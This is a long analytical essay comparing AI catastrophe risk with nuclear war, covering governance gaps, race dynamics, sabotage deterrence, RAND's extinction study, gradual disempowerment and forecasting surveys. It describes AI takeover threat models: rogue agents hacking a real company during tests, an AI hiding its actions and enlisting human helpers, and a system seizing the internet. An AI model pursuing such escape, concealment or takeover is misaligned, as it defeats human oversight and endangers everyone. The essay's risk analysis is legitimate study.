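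The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the Commission's first use of these powers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. Some argue that its research exemption applies to the companies' tests. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force doesn't cover the stage at which the hacking took place, or much of what a developer does with a model before it goes on sale.

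Courts can make AI companies pay for harm they cause. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied. The prospect of such payments makes companies more careful. But courts mostly act after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an AI system had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would have an expected loss of at most $10 billion. Hacking laws are also hard to apply to AI agents, because they usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent breaks into a real company while its makers think it is in a simulation.

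Investors have some power over companies that want their money. Securities law pushes companies to disclose serious risks, which is probably why Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought the shares when Anthropic went public in November. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that stock market pressure may have worked better when a company anticipated it than when investors reacted to a disclosed risk, though Altman may also have had other reasons to wait.

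### Whether anyone learns

So far the failures have been small enough to learn from. Within five months of the July incidents there was an accord with dates, an order to report rogue behaviour and a European inquiry. This supports Pinker's view that institutions react when they see damage, and sceptics can fairly say that the system is working.

However, the lessons have mostly produced promises, and nobody knows whether the companies will keep them when doing so becomes expensive. Nuclear history suggests that binding rules may come only after a worse scare. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere only in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

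### How nuclear controls compare

Governments have had 80 years to build controls on nuclear weapons, and AI has few equivalents.

| Type of control | Nuclear weapons | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | International inspectors visit nuclear sites in almost every country without the bomb | The Commission can test models sold in Europe, while American reviews depend on consent |
| Treaties | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 restricts who may have the bomb, although the last American–Russian limits expired in February 2026 | No treaty limits how capable a system anyone may build |
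| Test bans | Tests in the atmosphere have been illegal for most countries since 1963, and a worldwide network of sensors listens for explosions | No international rule limits training runs, and no sensor can detect a dangerous one |
| Physical locks | Many warheads have needed a code since the 1960s | Engineers could make chips report their location, but governments have no shared off-switch |

The nuclear controls have often failed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never formally taken effect. Even so, only nine countries have the bomb now, fewer than the 15 to 25 that John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it within about a decade. The controls are probably part of the reason.

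Diplomats are not now trying to build anything similar for AI. The declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain focused heavily on safety, while the one from New Delhi in 2026 stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the American delegation at New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions has no published text and no inspectors, so neither country can compel the other to honour it.

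AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, even if governments wanted to inspect it. A trained model is a file that someone can copy while leaving the original in place, whereas a warhead can only be in one place at a time. Private companies build the leading models, and they have commercial secrets to protect from governments and from each other. An operator can also switch a data centre from answering customers' questions to training a dangerous model within a day, so inspectors who only looked at the building would learn little.

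The hardware is easier to watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which governments tracked to control nuclear weapons. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips, and satellites can see the biggest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. Governments could record where chips go, check that old ones have been scrapped, and require firmware that reports a chip's location. The paper also suggests that an AI system could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was breaking an agreement. This would protect secrets that a human inspector might leak, although both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

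Monitoring hardware may only work for a limited time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds every year, which is faster than the amount of uranium in a bomb has ever fallen. It would need about 1,200 chips after four years and fewer than 50 after seven, few enough to fit in an ordinary office.

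### How a race weakens the checks

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The loser could end up at its rival's mercy. The race could start a war, perhaps over Taiwan. Or people could lose control of the AI, which would harm the winner along with everyone else. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but losing control of the weapon itself is new.

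Racing makes loss of control more likely because building a powerful system is faster and easier than building a safe one. Researchers would have less time to work out how to give AI the right aims, and their employers would move people and money away from that work. Secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Opponents of any new rule would say it would help the enemy, as critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already do. Developers would also disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious one would go first.

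Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a chance of more than three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high.

A simple calculation shows how a reasonable leader could accept a risk far above Compton's limit. Suppose a leader values winning with a safe system at 100 and losing control at 0. Waiting a year would make the system safe, but the delay reduces the value of winning to 98. With no rival, the leader should launch now only if the risk of losing control is below 2 percent. Now suppose a rival would win half the time if the leader waits, and the leader values that defeat at 40. Waiting is then worth only 69, the average of 98 and 40, so the leader should accept any risk up to 31 percent, even though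 the AI is no safer than before. If both leaders could be sure that the other would wait, they would go back to tolerating only 2 percent, which is why verification matters so much.

Some people see the danger as a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not remain passive in the meantime, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have the right aims.

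It is also far from clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear programmes, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some very capable chips. They cite research that traces claims of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources, including companies that would benefit from looser rules. The claims could still become true if enough people in Beijing decided that the US government believed them.

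Some checks on AI work despite competition between developers. European rules apply to anyone who sells a model in Europe, so an American company that obeys them is at no disadvantage there against a Chinese one. Competition discourages caution much more in work that companies keep to themselves, where a careful developer falls behind less careful rivals.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, think that rivalry between states could restrain AI as well as endanger people. They call this idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt formerly worked at Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

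Under this reasoning, a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has good reason to wreck the project. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Since every major power can work this out, none should dare to make a reckless bid for superintelligence.

Sabotage could begin with spying on a developer's messages and staff. Covert attacks might follow, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would be one of the most severe steps, short of a wider war. Defending against all this would be very hard. Putting a giant data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still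 get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists but must be maintained, as nuclear deterrence was. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that data centres will not be fortified. They also want governments to say in advance what they would attack and why, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that can distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

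The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on a guess about how close a rival's software is to an undefined threshold. A government that acts too early may start a war over a harmless product, but if it waits too long, the rival may already be able to defend itself. If a company improved its models a little each month, there might never be an obvious moment to object.

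Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the threat is believable. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Past cases mostly support their view. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was much weaker. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The attack could then start a nuclear war.

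Quieter sabotage is more plausible, but it may only delay AI development. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI developer could recover faster if it had kept a copy of its model elsewhere.

The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be useful even if the threat of sabotage were empty, because they would give the United States and China each some evidence that the other was not about to launch a dangerous system. Neither government has agreed to them.

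## Whether AI could end humanity or its control of the future

Losing control of an advanced AI system would not necessarily kill everyone. The system might have no reason to kill anybody, or it might try and fail. It might also run the world and leave people alive, which would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never regain control.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes how a small RAND team looked for a way that AI could cause human extinction. The team first hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It then tried to disprove this by examining scenarios that involved nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

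An AI probably could not end humanity with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 in existence. There are too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that engineered pathogens could in principle come closer to killing everyone they reached, but an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. In the full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely and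 would not rule it out. Survival would also be harder than the figure of 800,000 suggests, because a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, who would have to find food and one another.

The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere habitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it admitted it was unclear what AI would contribute.

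To cause extinction by any of these routes, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that would do the killing, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Most obviously, today's AI cannot run without people. If it killed the people who run power stations, it would soon lose its own electricity. This dependence protects people for now, but it also gives an AI that plans well a reason to wait until robots can do those jobs.

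Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still rejects a halt to AI development, because he thinks the benefits are too great to give up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He instead favours cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

The RAND team also thought an extinction threat would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice. This is convincing for a climate threat, because an AI would need an industry producing 30 million tonnes of gas a year to make 300 million tonnes in ten years, and scientists who measure the atmosphere would detect the gas. It is less convincing for a disease, which could spread around the world in weeks.

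People could also notice the damage without knowing its cause. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against another country while the AI agents continued their attack.

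Even if people correctly identified a rogue AI as the threat, they might have only bad options for stopping it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, using specialised AI against it, and destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. None was sure to work, and all could seriously harm people.

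### How the study's assumptions affect its answer

The RAND team considered only extinction, which is a very high threshold. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. At that rate, an AI could subdue the world by killing about a million people.

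The example is selective. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, about seven times the Dutch share of the population, and Britain kept fighting. The Dutch also had an invading army in their country and could expect to live under occupation, whereas people who expected extermination would have less reason to give up. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because taking control would almost certainly require far fewer deaths than extinction. The study's reassuring answer about extinction is therefore weak evidence about control.

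One reader replied that losing control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can make some of its members kill the rest, and that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. This is a good answer, because the survivors in the RAND scenarios live mostly because of distance and isolation, which protect people better from a single attack than from a ruler with centuries to find them.

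The team also considered only technologies that people already understand. This lets others check its calculations, but it biases the answer towards survival, because an AI that surpassed human scientists might invent something else. A list of ways to destroy a city drawn up in 1930 would not have included the atomic bomb. But critics who appeal to an unknown weapon are making a claim that can't be tested. It is fair to conclude that it would be very hard for AI to cause extinction with the tools the team examined, though nobody can say whether that holds for tools that don't exist yet.

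Finally, the team did not ask whether an AI would try. Its findings concern only the chance that an attempt would succeed, and estimating the overall risk would require multiplying that by the chance of an attempt. The study is therefore not evidence that AI will be harmless or that an attempt is likely.

The team recognised that looking at each route separately could also make survival seem too easy. An attacker might combine several methods, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Two disasters that each killed 99 percent of the people they struck would together leave 800,000 survivors, the same number as the single disease that kills 99.99 percent. A third would leave 8,000. Real death rates wouldn't combine so exactly, because the survivors of one disaster might be especially good at surviving another, but no single disaster would have to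 come close to killing everyone for the combination to threaten extinction.

### Who would do the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, go beyond the usual division between malicious use and loss of control. They ask whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, who. For each answer they tell a story about how it might happen:

| Who intends to kill | Example |
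|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over nearly all work and most political power. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and people starve. |
| States | Armies give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. One border violation triggers another until the whole world is at war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a disease and uses its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. |
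| Individuals | People who want humanity gone rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulated world, then carry it out. |
| AI itself | A social media system obtains a copy of a more capable AI. Together they seize the internet, win a war with the help of human allies and later use the survivors as raw material. |

Every case fits at least one class, and a case that fits several goes into the first of them. Critch and Tsimerman count a disaster as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, so a disease that left 800,000 people alive would qualify, although Vermeer's team would not have counted it as extinction.

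These stories are a response to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They don't show that it is likely, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely to follow from the last, would have only an 11 percent chance of coming true. But there are many possible stories, so the low probability of any one doesn't show that the total risk is small.

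The classification is more useful for deciding which checks matter. Police can look for individuals who plan an attack, but they can't do much about two armies with automatic rules for retaliation. Generals and politicians could rewrite those rules, though in the story they hesitate because backing down looks weak to voters. The classification also complicates any ranking of threats, because a drone war between states could count as a war or as an AI disaster.

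The story in which nobody intends to kill is the hardest to reconcile with the RAND study. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right for nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases, but people have driven many species extinct without meaning to, by clearing their habitat. Something similar could happen to people if an economy run by machines had no use for farms. But people would first have to lose the power to stop it, and that step gets little attention in the story.

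### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Companies, governments and ordinary people would hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, until people could no longer influence what happens to them.

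They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence on people's work is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI did the work, most people would no longer have wages to spend. Companies would then have less reason to produce what people need, and strikes would lose their force.

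Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need helped bring about public education and wider voting rights, since a state that depended on skilled workers and willing recruits had to offer them something. Rulers who can rely on oil money need their people less. They can pay off the elite and the army, and often give less attention to everyone else. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and if machines also replaced soldiers, it would have less to fear from a revolt or a coup.

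Culture has depended on people too. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. AI systems could sustain such a belief without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt its personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

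Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture cannot be relied on to keep one another in check, because each can also corrupt the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area may also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

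Competition makes it harder to keep humans in control. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in command may fear defeat by a faster rival. Both could be acting sensibly if they handed control to AI, and every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Training AI to follow instructions wouldn't solve the problem, because some of those instructions would be to win more market share or weaken a regulation.

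Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food or shelter. A hypothetical example shows how relative disempowerment could look like success. Suppose people direct 95 percent of the economy and AI directs 5 percent, and the human part grows by 2 percent a year while the AI part grows by 20 percent. After 40 years the human part would have more than doubled, but it would make up less than 3 percent of the total.

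People might then be richer than ever, yet unable to outbid machines for land or energy. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. People who relied on wages as a warning sign might therefore notice nothing wrong until very late.

Whether comfortable powerlessness would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a world to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they can't understand or influence. Most people arguably live decent lives already with almost no say in how the world economy works, but today's systems still depend on large numbers of people, who can withdraw their cooperation if things become bad enough. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people couldn't do that, and their comfort would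 last only as long as something else continued to provide it.

### Would people let it happen?

The argument is stronger on why people's bargaining power would weaken than on why they would lose it completely. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat many of them generously because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, helped by the strong institutions it already had. These examples suggest that laws and habits can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. They don't settle the matter, because pensioners live among workers the state still needs, and Norway still relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers.

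Ownership could protect people too. If they owned the machines, directly or through pension funds and governments, they would receive the profits even if their labour was worthless. This would depend on courts continuing to enforce their property rights against companies and officials who would gain by ignoring those rights. It also wouldn't help people who owned nothing when the change began, unless someone gave them a share.

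*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a gap in their argument, because AI development needs chip factories, electricity, investors and public order, and mass unemployment could disrupt all of them. Angry voters could also elect governments that restrict AI long before machines control the police. The process might stall halfway, perhaps after a severe crisis.

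Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan to stop human disempowerment, though they don't claim it is certain. They propose measuring it, for example by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much of the culture people consume comes from machines. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would expect people to remain in charge by supervising machines. Whether they do depends on competition, because a supervisor who must approve thousands of decisions a day, under pressure not to slow anything down, doesn't have much control.

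### Slow and sudden disasters

Security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024) that AI resembles nuclear winter more than the nuclear war people have compared it to. They expect it to disrupt the systems the world depends on, with effects that spread in complicated and uncertain ways. The early signs they mention are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

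The comparison with nuclear war works well for gradual disempowerment. Nuclear winter would starve people in countries that were not bombed. Similarly, people who never used AI could lose their jobs, their markets or the influence of their votes because others used it.

But nuclear winter would follow an event that nobody could miss, and the soot would mostly clear within about a decade. Gradual disempowerment would have no obvious starting date and would become harder to reverse over time. Early on, a government could require power companies to employ human managers, which would make them somewhat less efficient. Decades later, with no trained managers left, the same rule might cause blackouts. The harms the essay lists from 2024 are also far less severe than a famine that kills billions, so they show at most the direction of change.

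If an AI seized power within days, institutional checks would have to work beforehand, as they do for a nuclear launch. A slow loss of control would leave years for elections, lawsuits and new laws. But it would be hard to get enough people to agree that there was a problem while incomes were rising, and by then regulators might rely on the same AI as everyone else. Sceptics are therefore right that institutions have a better chance against a slow loss of control, provided that people use the time.

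How people picture the danger from AI may affect how they act. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack warn that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. A government that expects one decisive moment has a strong reason to try to reach it before its rivals. But planning only for a danger that develops slowly would be a mistake, since a system that improved very quickly might leave no time for gradual correction.

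A disaster could also build slowly for years and then happen suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. For instance, if a country let AI run its power grid and its last human engineers retired, nothing might go wrong for ten years. Then a fault those engineers could have repaired in an afternoon might leave the country without power or anyone who knew how to restore it.

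## Estimates that compare the threats

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known attempt to put AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases on one scale in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference for similar estimates. The participants also rated AI above nuclear war, but by a smaller margin.

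One person's judgement and an informal questionnaire are weak evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, ran a more careful exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events a year or two ahead.

Newer sources measure other things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reports a July 2026 study in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts about the next few years. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to human health.

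| Source | Year of estimate | Who estimated | Outcome | By | AI | Nuclear war | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Ord | 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% |
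| Tournament | 2022 | Experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Tournament | 2022 | Experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 2123 | 5% | – | – |
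| MIT and Queensland | 2026 | Experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Up to 21.5% | – | – |
| Lancet Commission | 2026 | Health researchers | Healthy years of life that better policy could save | 2100 | 10.4 billion | 9.35 billion | Only as part of AI |

The figures for biological attack in the first six rows also cover engineered pathogens that escape by accident. None of these sources estimates political instability separately. The tournament asked who would be first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030. Superforecasters gave Russia a 1 percent chance and non-state groups, which would include terrorists, 0.02 percent.

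### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade people who disagreed and then gave final answers. The table shows the medians of those final answers.

The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they paid them partly for predicting other participants' forecasts. This works well if informed people tend to converge on the truth, but it also rewards any mistake they share. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting one another gave lower estimates of risk from every source, which could reflect better judgement or just a better sense of what most people think.

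Hardly any participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money for persuading others. Some later complained about careless answers, including one from a forecaster who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Using the median limits how much a few such answers can affect the result.

### Why nuclear war leads on one measure and AI on another

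Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. The experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to do either.

The expert figures for AI, though, came from AI specialists, while those for nuclear war came from 13 nuclear specialists. People often study a danger because they already think it serious, and this effect may be stronger in one field than in the other. The superforecasters answered both questions as one group, so their figures are easier to compare.

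The Oxford formula helps explain the reversal. Its last factor is the chance that nobody survives a disaster once it has become global. Dividing the tournament's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of that chance. On the superforecasters' numbers, about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. On the experts' numbers, it is about 1 in 15 for nuclear war and 1 in 4 for AI.

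The forecasters thought that some people would survive a nuclear war because they live far from any likely target. Some forecasters similarly argued that AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. However, a hostile AI system, unlike a war, might adapt to the survivors.

Much of the disagreement about nuclear war was about nuclear winter. Experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was more than seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that what a nuclear winter would do divided the two groups more than the chance of war did. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

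The order also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.001 percent from nuclear war and 0.0001 percent from AI. For extinction by 2050, they put AI higher, at 0.03 percent against 0.01 percent for nuclear war.

Ord's definition, unlike the tournament's, covers a world in which AI systems have taken permanent control but most people are still alive. This difference may account for part of the gap between his 10 percent and the tournament's lower figures for AI.

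### What AI specialists expect

The survey by Grace and colleagues shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Researchers who were asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median of 5 percent. Others were asked for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and gave a median of 10 percent. The second event is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. The result suggests that many of the researchers had no settled number in mind.

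Among the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' survey, the median estimate for the next hundred years was also 5 percent, but the average was about 14 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so.

The figures in the MIT and Queensland study look much more alarming. The experts rated 24 risks from AI for 2025 to 2030 and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and the concentration of power at 18 percent. The chances stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed that people took some precautions.

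These figures depend on a low threshold. Under the study's definition, harm is catastrophic if it causes more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and COVID-19 killed about seven million people. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2030 at 0.01 percent, and its AI experts put it at 0.35 percent. Opinions have changed since 2022, but so large a gap between the study's estimates and the tournament's must come mostly from the definitions. Axios opens its article with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", although financial losses alone could meet the study's definition.

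People who run AI companies give high figures too. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, recalls that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and that Elon Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent. Amodei's phrase could include many outcomes short of extinction. These are the opinions of well-informed people, but comparing them with Ord's estimates requires guessing what they mean.

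### The Lancet Commission

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its findings on 11 October 2026. It put only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its top tier, for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. It considered both unlikely. Natalia Kanem, its co-chair, spoke of a "non-zero risk" of extinction this century.

The other 15 threats include obesity, smoking, air pollution, climate change, natural pandemics and conventional war. Terrorism and state failure are not among them, though terrorists might misuse AI. The Commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions because they are very unlikely this century. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to measure the danger (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified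 The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*).

To compare such different threats, the Commission counted disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life that people lose to illness, disability or early death. It modelled a plausible best case and a plausible worst case for each threat from 2025 to 2100. The difference between them, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the "amenable" loss, is roughly what good policy could save. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) and Dockrill give these totals:

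| Threat | Healthy years that policy could save by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

People lost about half a billion healthy years to COVID-19, so the figures for AI and nuclear conflict are each about 20 times as large. The totals can't be added together, because the same person might lose the same years to both obesity and poor education. The figure for climate change covers only the direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as heat and air pollution, so the true loss is probably larger.

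Obesity ranks above nuclear war in this table because the Commission multiplied the harm of each unlikely disaster by its probability. Its estimate that preventing nuclear conflict could save 133 million lives is therefore not a forecast of how many people a nuclear war would kill. A 2.5 percent chance of preventing a war that killed 5.3 billion people, the toll of the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, would give about the same number. AI and nuclear conflict are in the top tier because, unlike obesity, they might kill everyone.

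Anderson traced the Commission's odds of extinction from AI to the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put them at 0.4 percent and AI specialists at 3 percent. The odds are therefore older than the Commission's date suggests, and repeating them adds no independent evidence.

AI's place in the table also depends heavily on which of those two numbers one believes. If extinction cost each of eight billion people 40 years of healthy life, the total loss would be 320 billion years. Removing a 3 percent risk would then save 9.6 billion healthy years, and removing a 0.4 percent risk would save about 1.3 billion. By this calculation, which is not the Commission's own, AI could move from near the top of the table to below climate change.

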